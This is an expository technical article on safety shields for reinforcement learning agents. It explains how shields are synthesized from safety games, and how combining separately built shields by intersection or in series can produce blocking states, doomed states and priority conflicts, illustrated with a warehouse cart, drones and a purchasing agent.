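# Conflicts and deadlocks among independently synthesized safety shields

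## Safety shields and why they are built separately

A safety shield monitors the actions a learning agent sends to the system it controls and blocks any that could lead to a violation of a formal safety property. Most real systems must satisfy several such properties, and designers often compute a separate shield for each one. Even if each shield is correct, the combination can fail. The agent may reach a state where each shield allows some action but no action is allowed by all of them. It may also reach a state where no property has been violated yet, but the environment can force a violation later.

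A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment (for a drone, its position and speed), chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many steps it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Along the way it tries actions whose effects it does not know, and some cause crashes. Designers can subtract reward for a crash, but as the overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, a penalty does not guarantee safety, even once the agent has stopped exploring and only uses what it has learned.

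Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed a small component that reads the inputs and outputs of a design too complex to verify, and corrects an output only when it would violate one of a handful of critical properties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to a learning agent. The older theory of supervisory control, in which a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one, has much the same structure.

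### Computing a shield

In its simplest form, a safety property is a set $F$ of safe states, and the agent satisfies the property if it never leaves $F$. Many properties also depend on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, and whose inlet valve must hold each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Whether the valve may close now depends on when it last changed as well as on the water level. Designers translate such a property into an automaton, a small machine that records just enough of the past, and pair its states with those of the environment. In the paired system, the property is again a set of states. Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is instead a liveness property, because no finite flight proves that the drone will never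 arrive.

The designer also needs a model of the environment. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the model gives the set $T(s,a)$ of possible next states, without probabilities. These transitions form a graph on which a safety game is played. In each state the controller picks an action, and the environment picks the next state from $T(s,a)$. The controller wins if the play stays in $F$ forever. Treating the environment as an opponent, even when it is something like wind, means that the guarantee holds whichever of the possible next states occurs.

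The winning region $W$ is the set of states from which the controller can win this game. It is usually smaller than $F$. A car speeding towards a cliff is still on the road, and so still in a safe state, well after the brakes have stopped being any use. To find $W$, an algorithm starts from the safe states and keeps removing the hopeless ones:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : T(s,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

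Each round removes every state where no action is guaranteed to lead to a state in the current set. Removing a state rules out actions elsewhere that could lead to it, so the algorithm repeats the test on the smaller set until a round removes nothing, which must happen if there are finitely many states. The remaining set is the fixed point of the computation, $W$. Every state in $W$ has an action that is guaranteed to lead to a state in $W$, so the controller can keep choosing such actions forever. From a state removed in round $i$, the environment can force the play out of $F$ within $i$ steps.

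*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the computation with a delivery drone on a grid, with buildings in cells 5A and 5B and a wind from the southwest. In cell 4A, flying north can end in 4B or 5B, and flying east can end in 5A or 5B. Both actions risk hitting a building, so the first round removes 4A. In cell 3A, flying east can end in 4A, so that action becomes unacceptable in the second round.

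A program can avoid rescanning the whole graph by keeping a list of the actions that still work in each state. After removing a state, it updates only the states with a move into the removed one. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) propagate conflicts backwards this way in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*. With a careful implementation, the whole computation takes time linear in the size of the graph.

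The shield follows directly from $W$. The maximally permissive shield allows, in each state of the winning region, every action whose possible successors all lie in the winning region:

$$\sigma^*(s) = \{\, a : T(s,a) \subseteq W \,\} \quad \text{for } s \in W.$$

This set is never empty inside $W$, because the last round of the computation removed nothing. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) represents the same object as a blacklist of the moves that lead out of the winning region.

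One can check the result for the water tank by hand. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds and lets in up to two litres a second. The outflow may be zero, so the level can rise by six litres before the valve can close. Since the level has to stay below 100 litres, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. The game that produces this rule has 602 states.

The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the real environment can do. If a real gust can carry the drone two cells and the model allows for only one, the shield will allow moves that can crash the drone into a wall.

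### Why the most permissive shield is unique

A single safety property has exactly one maximally permissive shield. If a shield allowed an action in a state of $W$ that had a possible successor outside $W$, the environment could move there and then force a violation, so the shield would not be correct. Every correct shield therefore allows at most what $\sigma^*$ allows, and $\sigma^*$ is itself correct. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, state the result as a union of shields, where allowing every action that at least one correct shield allows again gives a correct shield.

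Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that liveness properties do not behave this way. Suppose a robot must eventually visit its charging station. One shield may let it wait ten steps first, and another a thousand. Both are correct, but the union of all such shields is not, because it lets the robot wait forever.

The argument also fails for probabilistic requirements. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, consider a process that moves at random into one of two states, each with a risky action that leads to disaster. The probability of disaster must be at most one half. Taking the risky action in only one of the states is acceptable, but taking it in both makes disaster certain. A safe shield must therefore forbid one of the two actions, but the requirement does not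 determine which, so no shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

For ordinary safety properties, therefore, two teams that start from the same model and the same property will arrive at the same maximally permissive shield. That shield blocks no action that is safe for that property, so it leaves as many actions as possible for satisfying other teams' properties.

### Masking actions and replacing them

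A shield as defined above produces a set of allowed actions, and engineers use that set in one of two ways. A pre-shield hands it to the agent before the choice. In software this is typically a Boolean mask over the actions, as in the library that Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, built for standard learning tools. A post-shield lets the agent choose first. If the chosen action is in the set, it goes ahead; if not, the shield executes another action in its place. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the names action masking and action replacement. (Some authors attach "pre" and "post" to the stage of the project instead. For Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, pre-shielding happens during training and post-shielding at deployment.)

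Masking leaves the final decision with the learning algorithm, but the algorithm must accept a mask. Replacement works with any agent, including one whose policy is already fixed, and the agent needs no information that a shield is present. However, replacement can complicate learning, because when the shield substitutes another action for the one the agent proposed, the reward belongs to the substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the proposed action or assigning it the reward that the replacement earned. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training, since the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions. They also suggest that the agent submit a ranking of actions, so that the shield can choose the first safe one.

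Heck and colleagues show that either form can be converted into the other. The actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged make up the allowed set of a pre-shield. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires choosing which safe action to substitute.

Choosing a replacement action becomes a problem when there are two shields. Suppose an agent proposes to drive straight on, one post-shield replaces this with braking, and another replaces it with swerving left. Designers can't tell from these replacements whether a third action, perhaps swerving right, would have satisfied both properties. They could tell by comparing the sets of actions that each shield allows. Designers who want to combine shields therefore do better to combine these sets before choosing an action.

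### Why designers build many shields

In principle, a designer can build a single maximally permissive shield by solving one safety game on the states that are safe for all the properties, but that game can be very large. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so even an algorithm that is linear in the size of the game graph is exponential in the number of variables. One robot on a floor of 100 cells has 100 possible positions. Six robots have $100^6$, or a trillion, joint positions, and if each robot has five moves, there are 15,625 joint actions to test in each state.

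ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, encountered this problem with a central shield that checks the joint action of all agents. They instead factor the state space and compute several shields, each responsible for a subset of the agents at any moment. Agents join and leave a shield as they move. Brorholt and colleagues give every agent its own shield. In their example of ten cars driving in a column, the full system has nineteen variables (ten speeds and nine gaps). A single car's shield uses only three: its own speed, the speed of the car in front, and the gap between them. In their case studies, computing separate shields took seconds instead of hours.

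Shield synthesis is harder when the agent cannot observe the exact state, because it must track the set of states it might be in, and even twenty states have more than a million such sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) addresses this by dividing the model into parts and computing a local shield for each. The parts can be smaller regions of a large area, or separate concerns such as tracking fuel and avoiding collisions.

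Sometimes the designer does not know in advance which properties will apply. Corsi and colleagues study a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, so the properties that apply at any time are a subset of a known list. With twenty properties, preparing a shield for every subset would mean solving more than a million synthesis problems. Corsi and colleagues instead synthesize twenty shields, one per property, and combine the relevant ones while the robot is running.

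Separate shields would be attractive even if joint synthesis took little computing time. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) lists several advantages of separate design in general. Different vendors can supply different modules, a change in one objective affects only the module responsible for it, and an operator can add or delete an objective on a system already in service, much like applying a software patch.

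### Combining shields by intersection

The plain way to combine shields $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ is to allow only what all of them allow:

$$\sigma(s) = \sigma_1(s) \cap \sigma_2(s) \cap \dots \cap \sigma_n(s).$$

Avni and colleagues use this rule for several agents that take turns steering along one path. The agent whose turn it is receives the others' allowed sets and picks from the intersection.

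If the controller takes only actions that every shield allows, every possible successor stays inside every shield's winning region, so no property fails at this step. If the shields are maximally permissive, this rule also never forbids an action that a single shield for all the properties would have allowed, because a controller that can keep all the properties together from some state can also keep each of them alone from that state. Intersecting the sets of allowed actions also takes very little computation.

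Each shield guarantees that its own set of allowed actions is non-empty throughout its own winning region, but the intersection of these sets may still be empty. The literature mostly assumes that this does not happen. Brorholt and colleagues define the combination only for compatible strategies, meaning those that share at least one action in every state. Avni and colleagues assume that the objectives are "mutually safety-closed", meaning that any finite path that can be extended to satisfy each objective separately can also be extended to satisfy all of them together. Under that assumption, they prove that the agent always has a safe move. But a designer who works on one property at a time cannot check the assumption, because it concerns how the properties interact.

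## When no action is allowed by every shield

Take shields $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ with winning regions $W_1, \dots, W_n$, and a state $s$ that lies in all of these regions. Each shield allows at least one action in $s$. The state is a blocking state if the allowed sets nevertheless have no action in common:

$$\sigma_i(s) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{but} \quad \sigma_1(s) \cap \sigma_2(s) \cap \dots \cap \sigma_n(s) = \emptyset.$$

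Some authors call this a deadlock of the combined shield. No property has been violated yet, but an agent that receives the intersection of the shields' allowed actions as a mask has no action to choose. If the shields are maximally permissive, every action may leave at least one shield's winning region, and from there the environment can force a violation of that shield's property.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a single shield computed from a safety game always allows at least one action. Shields that limit risk instead of excluding it can have the same property. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action with the least risky one available, so that action is always allowed. The paper also builds separate shields for individual adversaries, and intersecting such shields could still leave no allowed action. For example, if one pursuer is on the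 left and another is on the right, one shield may allow only a move to the right and the other only a move to the left.

Brorholt and colleagues rule out blocking by definition, since they combine only compatible strategies. In symbols, two strategies are compatible if

$$\sigma_1(s) \cap \sigma_2(s) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for all } s \in S,$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. A single blocking state anywhere in $S$ therefore means that the combination does not exist. Their theorems on combined shields keep this proviso: if the combination exists, it is safe.

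Compatibility is stricter than an engineer needs, because a blocking state is harmless if the agent can never reach it. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, requires only that no run of the shielded system end in a state without available actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the condition into its algorithm, which looks for the largest region where the agents' shields always allow some joint action that keeps the agents inside the region, and defines the shields only there.

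### A cart at a fork

A cart in a warehouse hall can wait or enter a one-way ramp. The ramp leads to a fork, where the cart cannot stop or reverse and must turn into the left or right bay. It then stays in that bay. One team's shield keeps the cart out of the left bay, where people work, and another team's shield keeps it out of the right bay, where the floor is wet.

For the first team, the safe states are the hall, the ramp, the fork and the right bay. Each of them has an action that leads to a safe state, so the first round of the computation removes nothing, and these four states form the winning region $W_1$. By the same reasoning, $W_2$ consists of the hall, the ramp, the fork and the left bay. The maximally permissive shields follow directly:

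| State | $\sigma_1$ (avoid the left bay) | $\sigma_2$ (avoid the right bay) | Allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | wait, enter ramp | wait, enter ramp | wait, enter ramp |
| Ramp | drive on | drive on | drive on |
| Fork | turn right | turn left | nothing |
| Left bay | outside $W_1$ | stay | – |
| Right bay | stay | outside $W_2$ | – |

The fork is a blocking state, although both shields are correct. Used alone, the first shield would always send the cart right and the second would always send it left, and neither property would ever fail. Testing each shield against its own property would therefore reveal no fault. Nor can either team repair the fork by relaxing its shield, because both shields already allow every action that is safe for their own property. (On the ramp the shields still agree on an action, though it leads only to the fork.)

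*Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Andersson, de Niz and Moreno, 2019) reports a conflict of this kind on real drones. Operators flew two small drones while software components called enforcers, which act as shields, replaced unsafe commands. One enforcer kept a drone inside a virtual fence, and another kept the two drones a minimum distance apart. When one drone approached, the separation enforcer pushed the other away until it reached the fence. The drone at the fence then stopped and let the first come too close if the fence enforcer had priority, or left the fenced area to keep its distance if the separation enforcer did.

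The drone software tests for blocking while the system is running. It represents each enforcer's allowed set as a logical formula over the possible actions. A solver (a program that searches for values that make a formula true) then looks for an action that satisfies all the formulas in the current state. If no such action exists, the state is blocking.

By then, however, the drone is already in that state. To find blocking states in advance, designers would have to check every combination of values of the variables the shields use. That is the large joint state space they hoped to avoid by building separate shields.

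### Checking shields two at a time

It is tempting to test a new shield against each existing one separately, but such tests can miss a blocking state. Suppose an agent has three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and three shields allow these sets:

$$\sigma_1(s) = \{a, b\}, \qquad \sigma_2(s) = \{b, c\}, \qquad \sigma_3(s) = \{a, c\}.$$

Each pair of shields has an action that both allow: $b$ for $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, $c$ for $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$, and $a$ for $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_3$. But no action is allowed by all three, because each shield forbids a different one of the three actions.

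The same construction works for any number of shields. If ten shields each forbid a different one of ten actions, any nine of them leave exactly one action allowed, but all ten together leave none. A robot with twenty shields, only some of which apply at any time, could therefore pass all 190 pairwise tests and still have no allowed action when three of the shields apply together.

Pairwise tests are enough to show that all the shields allow some common action when every allowed set is an interval on a single scale, such as a range of accelerations. If every two intervals overlap, the largest lower limit cannot exceed the smallest upper limit, so any value between these two limits lies in all the intervals. The result still holds for steering and acceleration together if each shield limits them independently. It can fail if a shield allows sharp steering only at low acceleration.

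### Why shields disagree

The options for handling a blocking state depend on its cause, which designers can identify from the joint winning region, the set of states from which the controller can satisfy all the properties forever. If the starting state is outside this region, no controller can guarantee all the properties. If the starting state is inside but the blocking state is outside, the agent could have avoided the conflict, but the combined shields allowed actions that led to it. If the blocking state is inside, a safe action exists but at least one shield forbids it.

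*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how a slight change can make compatible properties impossible to satisfy together. At each step, a controller receives a whole number $x$ and must output a whole number $y$. If $x$ is below 10, the next output must be greater than 9. If $x$ is 10 or more, the current output must not exceed $x$. A controller that always outputs 10 satisfies both properties.

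If the first property instead requires the next answer to be greater than 10, no joint shield exists. Each property is still easy to satisfy alone, the first by always answering 11 and the second by repeating $x$. But the environment can send 5 and then 10 at any time, and the second answer would then have to be both greater than 10 and at most 10. The joint winning region is therefore empty.

Real requirements can conflict in the same way. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues describe a drone carrying a donated organ to a hospital. One software feature must bring the drone down on the nearest land if the battery falls below 10%. Another must keep it flying fast enough to deliver the organ on time. When turbulence drains the battery mid-flight, the two features issue contradictory commands. If such turbulence is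 always possible, no flight plan can guarantee both requirements, however the designers combine the shields. They have to change a requirement, the available actions or the assumptions about the environment. Chu and colleagues propose weakening a requirement during the flight, for example by lowering the landing threshold to 5%, which increases the risk that the battery runs out.

The cart's conflict, by contrast, is avoidable. The cart can satisfy both properties forever by waiting in the hall, but both shields also allow it to enter the ramp. Neither team's computation removes that action, because each covers only one of the bays.

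Sometimes the agent could have avoided the conflict by checking its position earlier. For agents that know only a set of possible positions, Carr and colleagues give each region's shield the positions relevant to it and intersect the sets of moves that the shields allow. Suppose an agent may be in either of two regions, and its only safe move is west if it is in the first and east if it is in the second. The intersection is correctly empty, because no move is safe in both cases.

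The cause can also depend on what the model assumes. In the drone experiment, if the model lets the approaching drone chase at full speed, that drone can eventually corner the other inside the fence, and no controller can guarantee both properties. If the model instead requires the approaching drone to turn back at some distance, the other drone may be able to satisfy both by keeping away from the fence.

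A conflict is spurious when the blocking state lies inside the joint winning region. Suppose the fork has a third exit, straight ahead into an empty yard. The maximally permissive shields allow $\{\text{right}, \text{straight}\}$ and $\{\text{left}, \text{straight}\}$, so the cart can go straight. But if the first team's shield stores only one safe plan, "turn right", it allows only $\{\text{right}\}$, and the fork blocks again. Maximally permissive shields for an exact model never cause such a conflict, because they allow every action that a joint shield would allow.

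Restrictive shields are common because they often take less computation to build. Rodríguez and colleagues compare a shield that follows one precomputed controller with a shield that uses the whole winning region. The first may reject a safe output because it differs from the controller's choice. The second interferes less but takes longer to compute, so designers usually don't use the most permissive shield. The enforcers in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niz, Andersson and Moreno, may likewise use any subset of the safe actions. Two designers may therefore choose subsets that do not overlap.

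A coarse model has the same effect. In the original number example, one way to speed up the computation is to treat every $x$ below 10 as if it were 9. The coarse model then leaves out answers that are greater than $x$ but not greater than 9, because no such answer exists when $x$ is 9. If $x$ starts at 0 and the agent answers 2, the shield replaces that answer, for instance with −1, even though 2 violates neither property.

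A coarse shield that blocks safe answers is only a nuisance on its own, but it can conflict with another shield. Suppose the coarse shield allows only answers up to 0 or from 10 upwards at this step, and a second shield allows only answers from 1 to 5. No answer passes both shields, although 2 would satisfy every property. A more exact model would remove the conflict without weakening any property.

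### Correcting actions in series

The shields discussed so far supply sets of allowed actions. Post-shields replace actions, which can hide a conflict. Designers may connect them in series, so that each one receives the previous one's output. In the scheme of de Niz and colleagues, an enforcer may substitute any action from its allowed set.

Suppose the cart's agent proposes turning left at the original fork. If the left-bay shield runs first, it changes "left" to "right", the right-bay shield changes it back, and the cart enters the left bay. If the right-bay shield runs first, it accepts "left", the left-bay shield changes it to "right", and the cart enters the right bay. The last shield always determines the action, so designers who chose the order for convenience have given one safety property priority over the other, perhaps without noticing.

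Shields applied in series can break a property even in a state that is not blocking. Suppose two shields allow $\{a, b\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, so that $b$ satisfies both, and the agent proposes $c$. The first shield may replace $c$ with $a$, and the second may then replace $a$ with $c$, which the first shield forbids. If the designers pass the result through the series again, the same two replacements can repeat.

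Having each post-shield return a set of actions does not always avoid this, because intersecting the sets can create a spurious conflict. Cano and colleagues define a post-shield as keeping the proposed action if it is permitted and otherwise offering all the permitted alternatives. If the agent proposes $a$ in the example above, the first shield returns only $\{a\}$ and the second returns $\{b, c\}$. The intersection is empty even though both shields permit $b$, because the first shield lists no alternatives to an action that it accepts.

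Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, measured how the sequence of controls affects the results for a software agent that places purchase orders. One control replaces faulty price data, and another cuts an order to fit the budget. Suppose an order for 100 units lists a price of 5 each, the correct price is 20, and the budget is 1,000. If the price correction runs first, the cost rises to 2,000 and the budget control cuts the order to 50 units. If the budget control runs first, the cost appears to be 500, so the order stays at 100 units. The price correction then raises the cost to 2,000, and no later check catches the overspending.

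Besanson applied the two controls in both orders to 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, and the results differed in 86 of them. The order did not affect the verdict when the controls only accepted or rejected an action. Besanson's remedy is to run every control again on the corrected action and hold the action if any control rejects it. Holding is possible for a purchasing agent but not for a cart at the fork.

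*Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* gives a theorem about when a series is reliable, for enforcers that may hold back events but never replace them. If the first enforcer handles a safety property, the series produces exactly the output of one enforcer for both properties. Any beginning of a safe sequence is itself safe, so the second enforcer cannot break the first property by cutting a sequence short. The theorem fails for more general properties, because a sequence may become acceptable only once it is complete. It does not cover shields for moving machines either, because a car that receives no new command keeps moving, which may itself be unsafe.

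Software designers face the same difficulty on phones. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017) notes that work on enforcement for Android apps had paid little attention to interference between mechanisms. Other researchers had let developers specify what should happen when several enforcers respond to the same action, but the paper argues that developers still need to check that the combined result is what each enforcer should achieve.

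### Blocking and gridlock

In a blocking state, the agent has no action that every shield allows. In gridlock, safe actions remain, but none of them lets the agents make progress on their tasks. If the cart could brake at the fork and stay there, both shields would allow braking, so the fork would no longer be a blocking state. But one shield forbids the left turn and the other forbids the right turn, so the cart would stay at the fork forever, satisfying both safety properties without delivering anything.

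Finding a single state where no action is allowed by every shield is enough to establish blocking. Gridlock depends on what can happen afterwards, so a long wait doesn't prove it. A cart that has waited for an hour may still move in the next minute. Designers can look for gridlock by drawing the graph of all moves that the combined shields allow and searching for states from which no path leads to the goal.

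A single shield for all the properties prevents blocking, but the agent may still fail to do its job. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes a surveillance drone with six safety properties combined into one specification. These include flying only between connected waypoints and leaving a restricted zone within two time steps.

In their example, an operator orders the drone to stay at a waypoint inside the zone, and the shield sends it to a neighbouring waypoint instead. The planning software continues as if the drone had stayed. It then orders the drone to a waypoint that it cannot reach directly from its real position, so the shield has to override that command as well. This can go on indefinitely, and the drone may keep moving safely without ever reaching the position the software expects.

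No shield can guarantee that these corrections will end within a fixed number of steps, because that depends on later commands. Humphrey and colleagues instead construct a shield that stops correcting as soon as the commands allow, for example when the planner tells the drone to wait at a waypoint and the real drone has time to reach it.

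## When every path ahead breaks some property

On the ramp, both of the cart's shields still allow it to drive on, even though the only way forward leads to the fork, where no move is allowed by both. No property has been violated yet, but a violation became unavoidable when the cart left the hall.

The ramp is a doomed state, which means that it lies inside every separate winning region but outside the joint one. With $J$ for the joint winning region, a state $s$ is doomed if

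$$s \in W_1 \cap W_2 \cap \dots \cap W_n \quad \text{but} \quad s \notin J.$$

From a doomed state, the controller can still keep any one of the properties forever, but it cannot guarantee them all. The ramp and the fork are both doomed, but only the fork is a blocking state, where the shields have no common action. An alarm that detects blocking states therefore misses the ramp and goes off at the fork, when it is too late to do anything.

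### Computing the joint winning region

Designers could find $J$ by solving a single safety game on the states that are safe for all the properties. If the teams have already computed their winning regions, the designers can start from the intersection of those regions instead:

$$V_0 = W_1 \cap \dots \cap W_n, \qquad V_{i+1} = \{\, s \in V_i : T(s,a) \subseteq V_i \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

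Starting from the smaller set $V_0$ loses no state of $J$. A controller that can keep all the properties from some state can also keep each of them alone, so $J$ lies inside $V_0$. Each state of $J$ has an action that leads only to states of $J$, so no round removes any of them. When the rounds stop, the controller can stay forever among the remaining states, as in the game for a single property, so the remaining set is exactly $J$.

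For the cart, $V_0$ consists of the hall, the ramp and the fork:

| Round | States before the round | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall, ramp, fork | fork | turning left leaves $W_1$, turning right leaves $W_2$ |
| 2 | hall, ramp | ramp | driving on leads to the fork |
| 3 | hall | nothing | waiting keeps the cart in the hall |

The joint winning region is the hall alone, and the joint shield allows only "wait" there.

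Repairing a conflict only where it appears is not enough. If an engineer bars the cart from the fork, the ramp becomes a blocking state because its only action leads to the fork. The engineer must also bar the ramp so that the cart always has an allowed action. The computation repeats this repair in rounds across the state space until no blocking states remain.

### Why doomed states lead to blocking states

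Scanning for blocking states is enough to show whether any doomed states exist. If the shields are maximally permissive, the intersection of their winning regions equals the joint winning region exactly when the intersection contains no blocking state.

To prove this, let $I = W_1 \cap \dots \cap W_n$. The shield for property $i$ allows an action $a$ in a state $s$ exactly when $T(s,a) \subseteq W_i$, so all the shields allow $a$ exactly when $T(s,a) \subseteq I$. A blocking state is therefore a state of $I$ in which every action may take the play out of $I$. The first round of the computation removes exactly these states. If there are none, the computation stops with $J = I$, and no state is doomed. Otherwise, $J$ is smaller than $I$.

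Some doomed states, such as the ramp, are not themselves blocking. In a finite game, the environment can still steer an agent from any doomed state to a blocking state in finitely many steps, even if the agent obeys every shield. The proof numbers each doomed state by the round that removes it. Every doomed state gets a number because the game has finitely many states, and the blocking states are numbered 1.

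A doomed state $s$ with number $k > 1$ is not blocking, so the agent has at least one action that all the shields allow, and every possible successor of such an action lies in $I$. But round $k$ removed $s$ because every such action had a possible successor that was no longer in the set. Whatever the agent chooses, the environment can therefore pick a successor that an earlier round removed, which is a doomed state with a lower number. If it does so at every step, the play reaches a blocking state after at most $k-1$ steps. The ramp has number 2 and the fork has number 1, so the cart gets from the ramp to the fork in a single step.

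The agent violates no property before it reaches the blocking state, because its actions keep the play inside every winning region until then. An operator will therefore see a machine with no permitted action before any violation.

The proof describes what a hostile environment can do, but wind does not deliberately steer the agent toward a blocking state. Suppose every possible successor of an action has at least a 10% chance of occurring, and the agent is in a state with number 4. The chance of reaching a blocking state within three steps is then at least $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand, and may be no higher. In the other runs, the wind may carry the agent back into $J$. Test flights can therefore pass through a doomed state hundreds of times without reaching a blocking state.

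### Shields that forbid more than necessary

Cano and colleagues call a shield sound if it guarantees its property, and they call a sound shield minimally interfering if it blocks an action only when that action would make the guarantee impossible. Maximally permissive shields are both. Applying the two results above to shields that are only sound takes more care.

When the fork has a third exit into the yard, no state is doomed, but the fork is still a blocking state if one shield allows only "right" and the other only "left". So a blocking state no longer implies that a doomed state exists. If each shield allows at least one action in every state of its winning region, the existence of a doomed state still implies that some state in $I$ is blocking, because forbidding more actions cannot create a common action where there was none.

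Under the same condition, the environment can still steer the agent from a doomed state to a blocking one, since extra restrictions only reduce the agent's options. This result fails when a shield covers only part of its winning region, as a shield built from a coarse model may. Suppose the shield for the left bay is defined only in the hall, where it allows waiting, and in the right bay. This shield allows no action for a cart that starts on the original ramp, so the cart is stuck immediately. But the cart never reaches a state where each shield allows some action and the intersection is empty, so a test that checks only for conflicts between shields would miss this deadlock.

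The same restrictive shield is useful if the cart starts in the hall, because it keeps the cart off the ramp and so out of any doomed state. But the left bay's team could have chosen this restriction deliberately only if it had known about the right bay.

### Exchanging allowed sets while the system runs

If no state is doomed, maximally permissive shields can preserve all their properties together just by intersecting their allowed sets at every step. Avni and colleagues use this idea in a protocol where components steer a single path through a finite graph. Each component has its own objective, and at each step a scheduler randomly picks one component to choose the next vertex.

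Choosing at random which component acts next helps considerably in satisfying liveness objectives. In one example, a coffee-serving robot has to reach both ends of a row of four positions, and a different component is responsible for each end. If the components strictly alternate turns, the robot may step back and forth in the middle forever. If the turns are random, then with probability one each component will eventually get enough turns in a row to reach its own end.

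Choosing at random which component moves does not help with safety, because one bad move is enough to break the property. Avni and colleagues show this with a central vertex that has a red neighbour and a blue one. The first component must keep the path away from the red vertex, and the second must make it visit the blue vertex infinitely often. On its own, the second component can satisfy its objective by alternating between red and blue. But if the scheduler always gives it at least some fixed chance of moving at the central vertex, the path will enter the red vertex with probability one, whatever the first component does. Both objectives would hold if the path went back and forth between the central vertex and the blue one.

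The components therefore have to exchange their allowed sets before each move. In the example, the first component sends a set without the red vertex, so the second has to choose blue. Neither needs the other's objective, only the vertices the other allows at the current step.

The exchange works only if the intersection is never empty, and this is where mutual safety-closure comes in. Write $\mathrm{Pref}(\varphi)$ for the set of finite paths that can be extended to satisfy the objective $\varphi$. Two objectives are mutually safety-closed if

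$$\mathrm{Pref}(\varphi_1) \cap \mathrm{Pref}(\varphi_2) \subseteq \mathrm{Pref}(\varphi_1 \cap \varphi_2).$$

The cart's properties fail this condition because the path from the hall to the ramp can be extended to avoid the left bay or the right bay, but not both. For safety properties on a graph, the condition means that no path through the intersection of the winning regions enters a doomed state.

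Under this assumption, the components cannot get stuck. Suppose a path inside all the winning regions reached a vertex with no successor inside all of them. The path could then be extended to satisfy each objective separately but not all of them together, which contradicts the assumption.

The main theorem on safety splits each objective into a safety part, which requires the path to stay inside the objective's winning region, and a liveness part, which covers the rest. Suppose the objectives are mutually safety-closed, and the components' policies satisfy all the liveness parts with probability one on the graph that remains after deleting every vertex outside $I$. Then the same policies, combined with the exchange of allowed sets, satisfy all the full objectives with probability one on the original graph. Designers can therefore settle safety first and then work only on liveness. However,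 the protocol does not resolve conflicts, because the assumption of mutual safety-closure already excludes any between the safety parts.

Avni and colleagues define mutual safety-closure for two objectives and extend it to any number "by transitivity". That step is mistaken. Recall the three shields that each forbid a different one of three actions, and suppose that each action leads to a different final state. Every pair of these properties is mutually safety-closed, but a path that has reached the choice cannot be extended to satisfy all three. The condition has to hold for the whole family at once:

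$$\mathrm{Pref}(\varphi_1) \cap \dots \cap \mathrm{Pref}(\varphi_n) \subseteq \mathrm{Pref}(\varphi_1 \cap \dots \cap \varphi_n).$$

The proof that the components never get stuck uses this stronger form, so the theorem holds if one reads the assumption in this way.

A more serious limit is that the graph contains no adversary. The component whose turn it is decides the next vertex, and nothing can interfere. In a safety game, the environment may prevent a path from being extended even when a safe extension exists. In the earlier example with whole numbers, the condition on paths holds because any run that has broken neither requirement can continue safely if the next input is 20, which the controller can answer with 15. But the environment could still defeat every controller by sending 5 and then 10.

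For games, the condition is that whenever the controller can guarantee each property separately from a state, it can also guarantee all of them together from that state. This means $I$ must equal $J$, which designers can test by scanning $I$ for blocking states.

### Searching for conflicts before deployment

A scan of the whole intersection may find blocking states that the agent can never reach. Designers can avoid these false alarms by searching forwards from the starting state, following every action that all the shields allow to each of its possible successors. If the search reaches a state where the shields allow no common action, the agent can get stuck there.

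If the search finishes without meeting such a state, the agent can never get stuck or enter a doomed state. Every state the search visited is safe for all the properties and has a common action whose successors the search also visited, so the agent can continue this way forever. The argument applies to any sound shields, maximally permissive or not.

The search can also produce a trace, a sequence of steps that leads to the conflict, if it records how it reached each state. For the cart, the trace is hall, ramp, fork. A trace that starts inside $J$ and ends at a doomed state must leave $J$ somewhere, and the joint shield would forbid the action taken at that point. For the cart, this action is entering the ramp, two steps before the shields first disagree.

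Engineers who write requirements for real-time systems use a similar test. In *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020), Jéron, Markey and colleagues study whether every run that has not yet broken a requirement can continue forever without breaking one. They prove that a set of requirements fails this test exactly when there is a reachable, error-free state from which every possible next step breaks a requirement.

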